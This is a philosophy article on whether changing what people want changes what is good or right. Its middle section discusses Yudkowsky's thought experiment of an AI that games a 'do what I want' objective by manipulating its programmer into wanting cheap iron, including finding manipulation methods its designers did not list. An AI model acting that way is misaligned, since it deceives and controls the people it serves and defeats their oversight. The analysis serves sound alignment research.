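# Preference change and value stability: whether changing what people want changes what is right

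## Wanting, valuing and being right

Preference change is a change in what a person wants, or in how the person ranks one thing against another. It happens in ordinary life when people acquire tastes, drop ambitions, convert to religions or get used to things they once hated. Economists have often favoured models in which a person's basic preferences stay fixed and only their information changes. Philosophers have asked whether a change in what people want can alter what is good for them, or even what is right. The related question of value stability is whether people have deeper standards that stay the same while their particular wants change.

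The problem becomes practical whenever one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who might be a patient, a child, a customer or the user of an AI system. The agent can get the principal what they want, or change what they want into something easier to supply, as in a thought experiment about an AI that rewrites its programmer's desires. Whether that change counts as serving the principal depends on what changes when a desire changes.

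### Two cases

In the juice case, a person takes a pill that makes vegetable juice taste to them the way milkshakes used to. The pill comes from a reader's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), a blog post about what goals to give an AI. Yudkowsky had written that people do not welcome the thought of someone modifying them to want something easy to get. The reader pointed to ascetics, who seem to do this to themselves on purpose, and asked whether anyone would refuse the pill. A friend who cares about the person's enjoyment and, a little, about their health would pour them a milkshake before the pill. Afterwards the friend would pour juice, because it is now just as pleasant and is healthier.

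In the cruelty case, a similar pill leaves a person approving of kicking dogs and seeing nothing wrong with it. Nothing about the dogs has changed, and a kick hurts them as much as it did before. In neither case has anyone offered the person an argument or new evidence. Kicking dogs is a stock example in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments mean and what, if anything, makes them true. *Quasi-Dependence* (Berker 2020), for instance, examines what it would mean to say "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it".

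For each case, we can ask whether what the person wants has changed, whether what is good for the person has changed, whether what is right has changed, and which of these an agent acting for the person should serve. People easily mistake one of these questions for another, which causes a lot of confusion about preference change.

### What the person wants

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act, so that wanting tea means tending to do whatever you believe will get you tea. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure or of something seeming good. The disagreement matters little for the juice case, since a person who has taken the pill reaches for the juice, enjoys it and thinks drinking it is a good idea. Desires also differ from beliefs in what philosophers call direction of fit. A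 belief, like a statement, is at fault if it does not match the world, but a desire, like a command, is not at fault if the world does not fulfil it. So someone who starts wanting juice has not made a mistake about anything, which is one reason a changed desire is harder to criticise than a false belief.

A preference is comparative. Its basic form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) is "Agent A prefers X to Y", which describes a particular agent's ranking, whereas "X is better than Y" is an impersonal claim. Logicians write the preference as X ≻ Y and treat the relation as asymmetric, so if X ≻ Y, then not Y ≻ X. The person in the juice case has gone from milkshake ≻ juice to juice ≻ milkshake. Holding both rankings at once would be incoherent, but this person held them at different times, so a statement of someone's preferences is incomplete without a date.

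Neither notion captures what happens in the cruelty case. That requires the distinction between wanting and valuing that Watson drew in *Free Agency* (1975). In one of Watson's examples, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player thinks there is nothing at all to be said for doing this, not merely that other considerations outweigh what can be said for it, and wants to do it anyway. Watson called the considerations that move a person to act their motivational system. Their valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with their factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields judgments about what they should do, all things considered.

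In later arguments, a value system is a lasting valuational system, made up of the more durable standards by which a person judges both options and their own desires. Durability matters because, as Watson noted, a strong desire or a drug can colour someone's judgments temporarily. A person who approves of kicking dogs only while drunk has not acquired new values. Some feelings that seem like conscience also fall outside the value system. Watson describes someone who was brought up to avoid divorce in all cases and now sees no justification for staying married, but still recoils from divorce because of a desire left over from that upbringing.

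This separates the cruelty case from a similar one, in which a pill gives someone an urge to kick dogs that they find appalling. The pill changes a desire but leaves the person's value system as it was. The person in the cruelty case has lost the standards by which they would have condemned the urge. Watson argued that nobody can step back from their whole valuational system at once, because stepping back from some ends requires relying on others. If the new approval is deep enough, the person may have no values left on which to base an objection to it.

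Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* distinguishes two uses of the word "value". Calling equality one of John's values means that John regards it as good, while calling equality an important value means that it is good. A change in someone's values is always a change in what they regard as good, but it is a separate question whether what is good ever changes too.

Changes of desire also differ in where they start. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means; a final desire (many philosophers say "intrinsic") is a desire for something as an end. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Instrumental desires shift whenever the relevant beliefs do. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, use a choice between two lottery tickets. The chooser is indifferent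 until they learn that the ticket on the left has the winning number, and then strongly prefers it. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the expected utility of a ticket is

EU(ticket) = p(win) × U(prize).

The news raises the person's probability of winning to close to 1 but doesn't change how much they value the prize. They always wanted a winning ticket and have now found out which one it is.

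Not every change that begins with news works like this. Strohmaier and Messerli also describe an outgoing person who stops caring for social events after a letter tells them that someone they love has died. The letter caused a final desire to disappear without giving a reason for its disappearance. It did not show that parties were a poor means to something else the person wanted. So asking whether the person learned something is not enough alone to tell a change of belief from a change of desire.

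Three people might give up milkshakes for juice for different reasons. One has read that milkshakes are bad for the heart, and has changed a belief. Another has taken the pill, which changed a desire. The third has come to think it undignified to care how a drink tastes, and has changed part of a value system. All three now order juice, so an observer who saw only their orders could not tell which kind of change each person had undergone.

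Whether the pill changes a final desire depends on how one describes the drinker. If they ultimately wanted a pleasant drink, milkshakes were only a means to that, and the pill has changed which drink they find pleasant. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post said something similar about the ascetics, that they alter their instrumental values but keep their "terminal" (final) ones. If the drinker wanted milkshakes for their own sake, a final desire has gone. Either way the value system survives, since the drinker would have agreed beforehand that people may as well drink what they like.

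### What is good for the person

Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* describes the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare as the view that something is good for a person to the extent that the person desires it. On that view, the pill in the juice case makes juice good for the drinker. If the person in the cruelty case also wants to do what they now approve of, kicking dogs becomes good for them too, which is an awkward result for the theory. A theory that ties welfare to pleasure gives the same result when the person enjoys the new activity. A theory on which some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want allows us to deny that cruelty benefits anyone.

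These are all judgments about what benefits a person. One can hold that kicking the dog would be good for the kicker but still wrong, just as theft can be wrong even when it benefits the thief.

Having certain desires may also be part of a person's good. Watson imagines a life in which something steadily removes hunger and tasteless capsules provide nourishment. No desire for food would go unsatisfied, yet most people would feel they had lost something of worth. Counting satisfied desires before and after a change would miss this loss.

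### What is right

A standard of rightness is whatever determines which acts are right, given the facts. Desires can bear on rightness in two different ways, and the main difference between the juice case and the cruelty case is which way applies.

A desire works as an input when it is one of the facts to which an unchanged standard applies. Write S for the standard, d for the person's desires and w for all the other facts, so that the right act is S(w, d). The pill changes the desires from d₀ to d₁, and the friend's task changes with them:

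S(w, d₀) = pour the milkshake
S(w, d₁) = pour the juice

S is the same function in both lines, something like "give your friend what they will enjoy, with an eye to their health". Tastes fit easily as inputs to S. A dislike of green peppers is "a perfectly ordinary psychological fact", as Loeb observes in *Gastronomic Realism*, and a cook can take it into account like any other. Some of a person's own values also take desires as inputs. Watson points out that people value eating when food appeals to them, and do not think they have reason to eat regardless of their appetite.

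A desire, or an attitude such as approval, is a source when it determines the standard. The notation must then change to S_d(w), because a change in the desire or attitude d can change the standard. In the cruelty case, the dispute is whether a standard that permits kicking dogs has replaced one that forbids it, or whether the old standard still applies and the person no longer sees what it requires.

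Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator computes the sum of two and three, while an odd one computes what it displays when someone presses those keys. Suppose a prankster rewires both to display 6. The ordinary calculator is now broken, but the odd one's answer is correct, as any other display would have been. If approval is an input to morality, or is irrelevant to it, the pill in the cruelty case is like the prank on the ordinary calculator. If the person's own approval is the source of morality, the pill is like the prank on the odd one.

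The cruelty case also contains inputs, whatever one thinks about sources. Even if the standard never changes, the neighbours should now keep their dogs away from this person, which they had no reason to do before. The dog's pain is another input, and a mental one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) explains that an act may be wrong only because of the pain it causes, and that this need not be the kind of mind-dependence that realists and their opponents dispute.

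Rightness and approval can also change together without approval being the source of rightness. Berker makes the general point with utilitarianism. Suppose an act is required because it maximises happiness. Then if it did not maximise happiness it would not be required, and if it were not required it would not maximise happiness. Both conditionals hold, but the explanation runs in only one direction, from maximising happiness to being required. Calling approval the source of a standard is a claim about explanation. What the dress code "wear what your hosts approve of" requires varies from house to house with the hosts' approval, but that approval is still an input, because the code's authority comes from courtesy.

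People ordinarily seem to treat changes in taste differently from changes in moral view. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, borrows a joke about a child who is glad to hate spinach, "Because if I liked it, I would have eaten it; and it's yucky!" The child is applying a distaste that they would not have in the imagined situation. But it makes sense to be glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century because one would then have accepted slavery, which is wrong. Similarly, it is silly to be glad one never took the juice pill because one would now be drinking something disgusting, but sensible to be glad that nobody made one approve of kicking dogs. Enoch cautions that such tests show what moral talk is meant to describe, but leave open whether anything in the world fits that description.

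Metaethical theories disagree about whether changing what people want changes what is right. Subjectivists hold that moral sentences report attitudes, as *A Problem for Expressivism* (Jackson and Pettit 1998) puts it. In the simplest version, "kicking dogs is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of kicking dogs. On a response-dependent account, an act is wrong if specified people would disapprove of it under specified conditions. Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes without reporting them. They explain the word "wrong" by saying what it is to think something wrong, namely to disapprove of it (Schroeder 2010, *does expressivism have subjectivist consequences?*). Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant to state truths but systematically fail to, because nothing has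 the property of being wrong.

### What an agent should serve

In the juice case, the glass the person wants is also the one that is good for them and the right one to give them, so the friend's choice is easy. In the cruelty case, what the person wants, what is good for them and what is right may differ. The person wants help with the kicking and, on some theories of welfare, might be better off for getting it, but most people think they should not get it.

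In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that researchers trying to align AI with human values commonly assume that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. They object that it is unclear what this means once the preferences change. They propose instead to hold an AI assistant to the normative ideal of a good assistant. That could give the assistant a reason to refuse the dog-kicker that doesn't depend on what the dog-kicker now prefers, though someone still has to specify how a good assistant treats a change of mind.

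Tom McCabe, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, posed a harsher version in which some outside power has reprogrammed everyone, killers and victims alike, to like murder. An AI could follow people's earlier preferences, either by reprogramming them back or by stopping the murders by force, which would cause a great deal of distress. Or it could adopt the new preferences and help. Most readers will want the AI to follow the earlier preferences. But an agent that always did so would keep pouring milkshakes for someone who now prefers juice, and always following present preferences would mean helping with the murders.

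Judging a change by the person's earlier value system works better than either rule, since under those standards changes of taste were acceptable and cruelty was wrong. But this approach has its own problem, which McCabe also saw. Someone who arrived from 1800 and judged every anti-slavery argument by their old standards might never take one seriously.

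## How serving desires gives a reason to change them

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* argues that an agent built to satisfy someone's desires has a reason to change those desires, and that this reason comes from the goal itself rather than from a mistake in pursuing it. If so, the choice between a person's earlier and later preferences matters more.

### The programmer and the iron atoms

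A programmer builds an AI and gives it the principle "Do what I want." Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build an AI's goals out of an English sentence, but supposes for the sake of argument that the attempt goes fairly well. The AI has a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, and it chooses whatever it expects to produce the highest number. The programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to get. Y is easy to make and lasts well, and Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms. These are the scores in the post:

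| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly desires X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly desires Y | 0 | 60 |

The AI gets some points for supplying what the programmer wants weakly, more for what they want strongly, and none for what they don't want. The post gives no formula, but the scores fit strength of desire × quantity of the desired thing, with a strength of 1 for a weak desire and 2 for a strong one.

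If the AI leaves the programmer's desire alone, the best it can do is make 20 units of X, for a score of 20. Making 30 units of Y (iron) instead scores 0, because the programmer has no use for it. Giving the programmer a strong desire for Y and then making X also scores 0. Giving the programmer that desire and then making 30 units of Y scores 60, so an AI that compares whole plans will choose this one.

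Switching the programmer's desire from X to Y and strengthening the desire would each raise the score on their own. If the programmer came to want Y only weakly, 30 units would score 1 × 30 = 30, which beats 20, because Y is easier to supply. If Y did not exist, the AI could still raise its score from 20 to 2 × 20 = 40 by making the programmer crave X. The formula has no ceiling, so every further iron atom adds to the total, which is why Yudkowsky says that this AI destroys the world.

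The AI has followed its instructions, since the programmer ends up wanting iron and having a great deal of it. But the programmer's desire is part of the outcome the AI is scoring, so the AI can arrange the desire as well as the supply of iron. The friend in the juice case also let the drinker's desires decide what to pour, but took those desires as given and chose only the drink.

### Repairs that leave the reason in place

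Yudkowsky argues that an AI built to satisfy a programmer's desires would have a motive to change them even if its score ignored how strong they were. Suppose the designers cap the score, so that the AI gets 1 if the programmer has what they want and 0 if not. Intensifying a desire or piling up iron would no longer help, but the AI would still have a motive to make the programmer want whatever it can supply with the greatest certainty.

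Some invented figures show how this works. Say the AI has a 90% chance of obtaining X and a 99.9% chance of obtaining Y, and an attempt to change the programmer's desire works 98% of the time. Leaving the programmer alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Changing the desire and then supplying Y has an expected utility of

0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 0.979.

If the AI can still pursue X after a failed attempt, that adds 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, for a total of about 0.997. In that case, if trying has no downside, the AI gains from trying whenever Y is slightly more certain than X, however unlikely the attempt is to work. The AI would have no such reason to change the programmer's wants only if they were already as easy to satisfy as any others.

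Another proposed fix forbids the AI from modifying the programmer at all. Yudkowsky objects that talking to someone modifies them, so the AI could not talk to the programmer, even to report that X was running short or to ask how much of it the programmer would like. Taken literally, the rule would even stop the AI from handing over X, since noticing this would modify the programmer.

A narrower rule might forbid specific methods, such as drugs and brain surgery, and allow conversation. The AI would then have a motive to look for unlisted methods, including indirect ones, and Yudkowsky assumes that it would be far better at finding them than the people who wrote the list. One reader of the post imagined a story in which an AI that always follows orders manipulates everyone into ordering something horrible. Another imagined a nearly all-powerful AI whose first act is to start philosophy classes.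 The students find meaning in their lives and lose all desire to hurt other people, and the reader asked what was wrong with that. The question is hard to answer, which shows how hard the list would be to write. Banning the classes would probably mean banning ordinary education too, but allowing them would let a very persuasive AI teach people to want iron.

Capping the score changes how much the AI can gain, and the bans limit the ways it can gain it. With any of these measures in place, the AI still rates a future by whether the people in it have what they want at that time. Yudkowsky says that people do not judge futures this way. If they did, they would say "Go ahead and modify us to strongly want something cheap!"

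### Fixing the target before the AI starts

Yudkowsky concludes that, as a general rule, nobody can patch a flawed design for "Friendly AI", AI that reliably acts for people's good. A commenter on the post replied that this flaw has a fairly obvious patch, which is to define human values by what happened before the AI started running. Other readers had made similar suggestions, such as letting the quantities vary while holding the programmer's desire fixed, or telling the AI to do what its creator wanted when creating it. *Alignment*, a 2024 post, suggests a similar goal, which is to do what a particular person from before superintelligence would have wanted after careful thought.

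If the AI always uses the programmer's original weak desire for X, the scores become:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer still desires X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer now desires Y | 20 | 0 |

The AI now gains nothing by making the programmer want iron, because iron scores 0 whatever the programmer comes to think of it. The capped version works too, because it no longer matters how reliably the AI can supply Y. So the patch removes the incentive in Yudkowsky's example, and the claim that no patch works is too strong. But the commenter and Yudkowsky may disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky objected to the rule for rating futures. The patches that failed kept that rule and adjusted things around it, whereas this one replaces it.

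The two rows of the new table are identical, so the AI has no reason to change the programmer's desire for its own sake or to leave it alone. Suppose getting X requires a mine that the programmer would block. The AI could gain by talking the programmer out of the objection. It would treat this as a drawback only if the programmer's original preferences included a wish not to be manipulated or a wish for there to be no mine.

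People also sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Tom McCabe asked whether an AI should take its target from humanity once, at the start, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's view, asks whether anyone would want to be stuck with an "off-the-cuff definition a million years later". But an AI that recalibrates to whatever people come to want has the same reason as before to influence what they want.

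A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a way between these: the AI would choose its actions by people's previous morality, which might or might not require it to undo a given change. People's earlier preferences can include preferences about change. Someone might want an AI to keep up with their tastes in food but ignore any taste that the AI itself had caused. A fixed target that included this preference would allow for some changes of mind without rewarding the AI for causing them. But the AI would first have to find out what the person had wanted, and then tell the two kinds of change apart. The reader who proposed using the creator's wishes at the time of creation admitted that the AI would need a lot of background knowledge and intelligence to do so.

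Fixing an AI's target to the preferences people hold on a particular date does not improve those preferences. If a slave owner had built such an AI, its permanent target would include slavery.

### The two calculators

Yudkowsky explains what is wrong with "Do what I want" using the two calculators from the discussion of the cruelty case. The ordinary one computes 2 + 3, and the odd one computes its own display. The AI in the example resembles the odd calculator, because whatever the programmer ends up wanting becomes the correct thing for the AI to have supplied. Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the ordinary calculator.

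The post's next example is an ordinary calculator that needs to pass its question on to an AI. The calculator is clever enough to build the AI but has no insight into its own circuits. It cannot print out its question, which is extremely complicated, so its best plan is to have the AI find the question by examining the circuits. The original problem would return if the calculator instead used a rule that gave the AI 1 point whenever its answer matched the question the calculator was asking and 0 otherwise. The AI could then rewire the calculator to ask something trivial and answer that.

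The calculator needs an AI that treats the circuits as evidence of what the question is, and keeps answering that question if the circuits later change. Yudkowsky did not explain how to build one, and said parts of the problem were still unsolved. The commenter's patch has the same structure. The AI learns what to aim at from the programmer's mind as it was before the AI started, and ignores any changes it then makes to that mind.

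### "Right" as a fixed question

Yudkowsky sees the AI problem as the counterpart of an old worry in moral philosophy, that if "right" only expresses a preference, then anything that anyone wants is right. He answers that "right" refers to a fixed question. For humans, the question is roughly "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" plus about a thousand other concerns, which nobody can list in full. Saying "I should do X" means that X answers this question.

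The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised the view differently, as the claim that I should do X if I would attempt X were I fully informed. Yudkowsky wrote the post to reject that summary. On Ord's version, a strong enough pill might change what I should do, because it might change what I would attempt even if I were fully informed.

*The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published ten days earlier, describes a similar pill that makes people want to kill. Yudkowsky treats rightness as a one-place function, whose only input is a situation. The function checks whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on. A two-place function would also take a person as input and apply that person's current standards. The pill would change the output of the two-place function but not of the one-place function, so killing would remain wrong even if everyone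 took the pill. Someone who took it might well kill people, but something other than morality would then be controlling their actions.

A brain works out these moral answers, and the pill changes brains. Yudkowsky addressed this in the comments on *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (Yudkowsky 2008), where a reader, Tyrrell McAllister, had asked how morality differed from a preference in ice cream. McAllister pointed out that to persuade a friend to choose rocky road over almond praline, you would mention that rocky road contains walnuts, without bothering to add that the friend likes walnuts. So an argument about ice cream seems to cite features of the world, just as a moral argument does.

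Yudkowsky's test is to ask what would be right if the preference changed. If I came to prefer almonds, it would be right for me to choose the praline, so my liking for walnuts was part of the justification all along, even if nobody mentioned it. If I came to enjoy killing, it would still not be right for me to kill. The brain causes both judgments, just as an ordinary calculator's transistors cause it to display 5, but 2 + 3 is not a question about transistors. In the terms used earlier, a taste for walnuts is an input to the standard, while approval of killing is neither an input to it nor its source.

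The question is fixed only in a loose sense. Yudkowsky says that moral arguments can change people's deepest values, and even what they accept as a moral argument, but that all these changes develop from one starting point (he and Ord went on to discuss how far they could go). An earlier post, *Could Anything Be Right?*, explains why there has to be a starting point. If the word "right" had nothing built into it, "I don't know what is right" would be no different from "I don't know what is wakalixes", where "wakalixes" is a nonsense word. Nor could anyone build a superintelligent machine to find the answer, because they couldn't tell a program that was searching for morality from one that was searching for something else.

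It is harder to say what determines which question a person is asking. In the comments on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, the follow-up to the calculator post, a reader named Richard asked how we could tell two people who mean different things by a moral word from two people who mean the same thing, one of whom is miscalculating. When a calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3, we say it is broken, but we could also say it is working perfectly and computing the sum plus one. We call it broken because people make calculators to do arithmetic. But as another reader observed, natural selection "designed" human beings only to copy their genes.

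A third reader, Psy-Kosh, answered that the relevant computation is the one a brain performs when it tries to work out what it should do. Richard replied that this raises the same problem again, because the same physical brain fits many descriptions of what it is computing. Someone else remarked that our models of the physical world are always incomplete too, yet we still build bridges that stand. That answer is fair only if there is a fact about which question the brain is asking, and we just know it imperfectly. If there is no such fact, an AI that examined the programmer's brain would have to choose a question.

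### Welcome changes and the charge of relativism

Readers also disputed the claim that people would not want to be modified to want cheap things, citing the ascetics and the juice pill among their examples. One commenter wrote, "I wouldn't mind being blissed out by iron atoms, to be quite honest." The reader who replied that ascetics change only their instrumental values conceded that this would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to test.

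These examples show that Yudkowsky overgeneralised about people, but they weaken the argument about the AI less. An ascetic chooses simpler desires for the sake of something they already value, such as peace of mind. The AI would change the programmer's desires even if the programmer had no such reason to welcome it. An AI aimed at the ascetic's original values could help with the change, because the change would serve those values. The same may be true of the person who would happily be blissed out by iron, if they value bliss and don't mind where it comes from.

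The charge of relativism is more serious. Allan Crossman accepted that whether an act is good by the standards a given person cares about is an objective matter. But he argued that Yudkowsky had offered no way to show that one set of standards is more correct than another without appealing to one of the sets, and that this is what people usually call moral relativism. One defender replied that a relativist would not morally judge a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that values only paperclips, whereas on Yudkowsky's view we can call it an abomination.

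Yudkowsky answered that the theory is "real and objective, just not universal". He argued that whether someone has pulled a child off the train tracks does not depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings, and that "good" refers to facts of that kind. The commenter Roko objected that Yudkowsky had taken some personal beliefs and feelings, turned them into a definition and claimed the result was objective. Someone who started with different beliefs would have reached a different definition, so there might be six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person then alive.

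Richard raised a related objection. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, they disagree. But if each is talking about their own standards, both could be correct. Yudkowsky replies in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) that Bob has no "direct, unmediated, veridical access" to what his own morality implies. Bob can therefore be wrong about abortion by his own standards, and if Sally shares those standards, they disagree about what the standards imply.

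That answer works only as far as people share a question. Larry D'Anna, commenting on *Inseparably Right*, argued that they must, because the capacity to respond to moral arguments is a complex product of evolution and so must be much the same in everyone. George Weinberg saw no reason to expect people's ideas of what is good to converge. Yudkowsky gives up the claim for non-human minds, accepting in *The Meaning of Right* that no moral argument would move a paperclip maximiser.

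Whether the view counts as relativism depends partly on which kind of dependence "relativism" refers to. On Yudkowsky's account, changing what someone wants cannot make a wrong act right, which is enough to condemn the AI that makes its programmer want iron. But what "right" means depends on the kind of mind using the word, as it does on the rigid accounts some philosophers defend. Manon de Gaillande, another commenter on *Inseparably Right*, noticed that the same reasoning would work for a paperclip maximiser that began to wonder about morality. One could tell it that "good" means whatever maximises paperclips, and that it has no reason to care about minds that drag children off train tracks.

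## When the standard of rightness is taken from our responses

Yudkowsky wanted "right" to keep its meaning when people's desires change, but had trouble saying what gives it that meaning. Many moral philosophers have answered with response-dependent accounts, which make people's disapproval a source of the moral standard. On such an account, a pill that makes people approve of kicking dogs might make it permissible to kick them, depending on whose responses count and when they have them.

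Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the general form of these accounts. An act x is wrong if and only if

every being of sort B who considered x under conditions C would disapprove of it.

The people whose responses set the standard might be the agent's neighbours, all living humans or a set of imaginary perfect judges, and they might have to be calm and well informed. Such a theory is attractive because it needs no mysterious moral facts beyond people's attitudes, but still allows people to make moral mistakes, even all at once. For example, if the standard is how the members of a crowd would respond when sober, they can be mistaken when they drunkenly cheer at a dog being kicked.

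The form needs restrictions because almost anything fits it. In Vallentyne's example, a thing is square if and only if perfect squareness-detectors would perceive it as square, but nobody concludes that shapes depend on responses. One remedy is to limit B to beings that actually exist.

The definition requires every member of B to respond the same way, so an act is neither permissible nor wrong if some would approve of it and others would disapprove. Vallentyne can accept a small middle category like this. But if B is everyone in a town and one resident takes the cruelty pill, not everyone there would disapprove of kicking dogs. Under the definition as written, kicking dogs then stops being wrong for the whole town. A more careful definition could disregard outliers. To avoid this complication, the discussion below assumes that the whole town takes the pill.

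### Lewis on what we would value

The philosopher David Lewis presented a well-known theory of this kind in *Dispositional theories of value*, published in 1989 and reprinted as Lewis (1999). On this theory, values are roughly what we are disposed to value. More precisely, a thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis saw that this definition leaves a lot open, including what valuing is, who "we" are and which conditions are ideal.

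López de Sa (2006) explains in *The Case against Evaluative Realism* that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa, a smoker at the time, often wanted a cigarette but also wanted to be rid of that desire, and so desired smoking without valuing it.

"We" are the people disposed to value the thing in question exactly as the speaker is. Someone who takes the cruelty pill is no longer part of their old friends' "we", at least when it comes to dogs. Conditions are ideal when people have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that they can have. For kicking dogs, this presumably includes imagining the kick as vividly as possible from the dog's point of view. Some critics would also require knowledge of all the relevant facts. Lewis thought this knowledge mattered for weighing values against each other but not for settling what the values are.

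On this theory, whether the pill changes people's values depends on how it works. Suppose it only dulls their imaginations, so that the dog's pain no longer occurs to them. If they would stop approving once they pictured the pain properly, their approval is a mistake by their own standards. But if they could picture it in full and still want to want to kick the dog, kicking dogs is among their values. The same test applies to welcome changes of mind. A slave owner who would always have recoiled from slavery if they had fully imagined a slave's life was mistaken all along, and did not need new values to find this out.

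Before presenting the paper in 1989, Lewis reportedly joked, "I am the person Moore warned you against." Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* explains that G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica*, had attacked the idea that "good" means what we desire to desire, which Pigden traces to an 1897 talk by Bertrand Russell. Moore pointed out that people can sensibly wonder whether what they desire to desire is good, which would be a silly question if the two meant the same. A thoughtful dog-kicker might wonder this. The usual reply is that a correct definition need not be obvious to everyone who understands the words, though Pigden thinks a revised version of Moore's argument still refutes Lewis.

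Lewis wrote that the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been disposed differently, but that "it comes too close for comfort". Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes Lewis's example. We might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value seasickness and petty sleaze above everything else, and it seems wrong to say that they would then have been values. Lewis considered tying the theory to the dispositions we actually have, so that those we might have had don't count, but he thought this would "hinder the expression of our worry" without removing it.

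As a result, commentators classify Lewis differently. Vallentyne lists him among defenders of accounts that hold the relevant dispositions fixed, while López de Sa draws on him for a theory on which values change when dispositions do.

### Judging each act by its own time and place

On the simplest non-rigid account, whether an act is right depends on how people in the agent's society would respond to it at the time of the act. If the town takes the pill on Tuesday, kicking a dog is wrong on Monday and permissible on Wednesday. If the pill wears off on Friday, kicking a dog becomes wrong again, but the kicks on Wednesday remain permissible, and nobody should feel guilty about them.

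Vallentyne calls this the problem of depraved reactions. A mutation or a change in the atmosphere might cause people to approve of torture for fun, and on the simple non-rigid account it would then be permissible. Vallentyne finds this result crazy. Most of us would say these people had become depraved and their responses were irrelevant.

A non-rigid account can reduce the problem by asking how the townspeople would respond if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. Benevolent people would probably not approve of kicking dogs. But if the answer still depends partly on their actual dispositions, what is right can change when those dispositions do. Vallentyne also thinks that non-rigid accounts may suit the different task of judging people from their own perspective. We can say that the dog-kicker acted well by their own standards without saying that the kick was permissible.

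For matters of taste, a non-rigid account seems correct. López de Sa thinks *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny if our sense of humour changed so much that the show stopped amusing us. This fits the joke about spinach and the juice pill, since a drink stops being delicious once nobody enjoys it.

López de Sa believes that moral values work the same way. In the example, a friend named Santi tells a lie. Given our present dispositions, it is good that Santi lied, but it would not have been good if we had been stricter about lying. López de Sa admits that many people say they don't share this intuition. Probably even fewer would share it if the example were kicking dogs.

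The better argument for a non-rigid account is about motivation. Lewis thought there must be some connection between something's being a value and people's pursuing it, although he called the connection "multifariously iffy". If something is a value, those of us in ideal conditions will value it, that is, desire to desire it. If our desires are as we want them to be, we will desire it, and if nothing else matters more to us, we will pursue it.

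López de Sa argues that this chain holds necessarily only if values follow the dispositions people have in the situation under discussion. If the town's old responses still determine what is wrong after the pill, the townspeople could know that kicking dogs is wrong, imagine it in full and not care. López de Sa thinks such people are conceptually impossible. Other philosophers, such as David Brink, think people can know what is good and be unmoved by it. The cruelty case seems easy enough to imagine that way, which favours Brink.

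### Fixing whose responses count

A rigid account uses the same people's responses, under the same conditions, to judge every act. If it uses the townspeople's responses from before the pill, kicking dogs is still wrong on Wednesday, and the townspeople who approve of it are depraved. This solves the problem of depraved reactions, because what people come to approve of later, or might have approved of, has no effect on what is wrong.

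Vallentyne describes two common rigid accounts. The ideal observer theory takes the standard of rightness from the responses of imaginary beings who might be, for instance, fully rational and perfectly benevolent. A speaker-indexed account takes it from the responses of the speaker's own society at the time of speaking.

Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, the view that wrongness does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Suppose that the chosen people disapprove of exactly those acts that fail to maximise happiness. Because the account holds fixed the people, the conditions and even the laws governing their reactions, an act that fails to maximise happiness is wrong whatever anyone later feels about it. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness would then just be the failure to maximise happiness, and that the responses only helped us to identify this property.

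A rigid account uses our disapproval to identify a property of acts, which an act can have even if nobody disapproves of it. We can define water in a similar way, as the stuff with the same chemical structure as the clear liquid that we drink and that flows in rivers. Facts about rivers and drinking help us identify H₂O, but they are not part of what water is. If some other clear liquid later filled the rivers and people drank it, it would not be water in our sense of the word.

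The argument depends on three assumptions, which Vallentyne states explicitly. The first is that people's disapproval is a reaction to features of the act, so that some features guarantee it. The second is that when several features do this, such as deception, broken agreements and pain, "having at least one of them" counts as a single property. The third is that two properties that necessarily go together are the same property.

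The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties* (Smith 2024) argues that philosophers should not identify a response-dependent property with whatever gives rise to it. Some of them use "blameworthy" to mean something like "having acted wrongly from ill will". Smith thinks that acting this way makes a person blameworthy, but that being blameworthy is being worthy of blame. Someone could similarly say that the dog's pain makes the kick wrong, but that being wrong consists in a relation to our disapproval. If so, "objectivism" is the wrong name for a rigid account. But this would make no difference in the town's case, because later approval would not change what is wrong under either description.

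### Two speakers and two times

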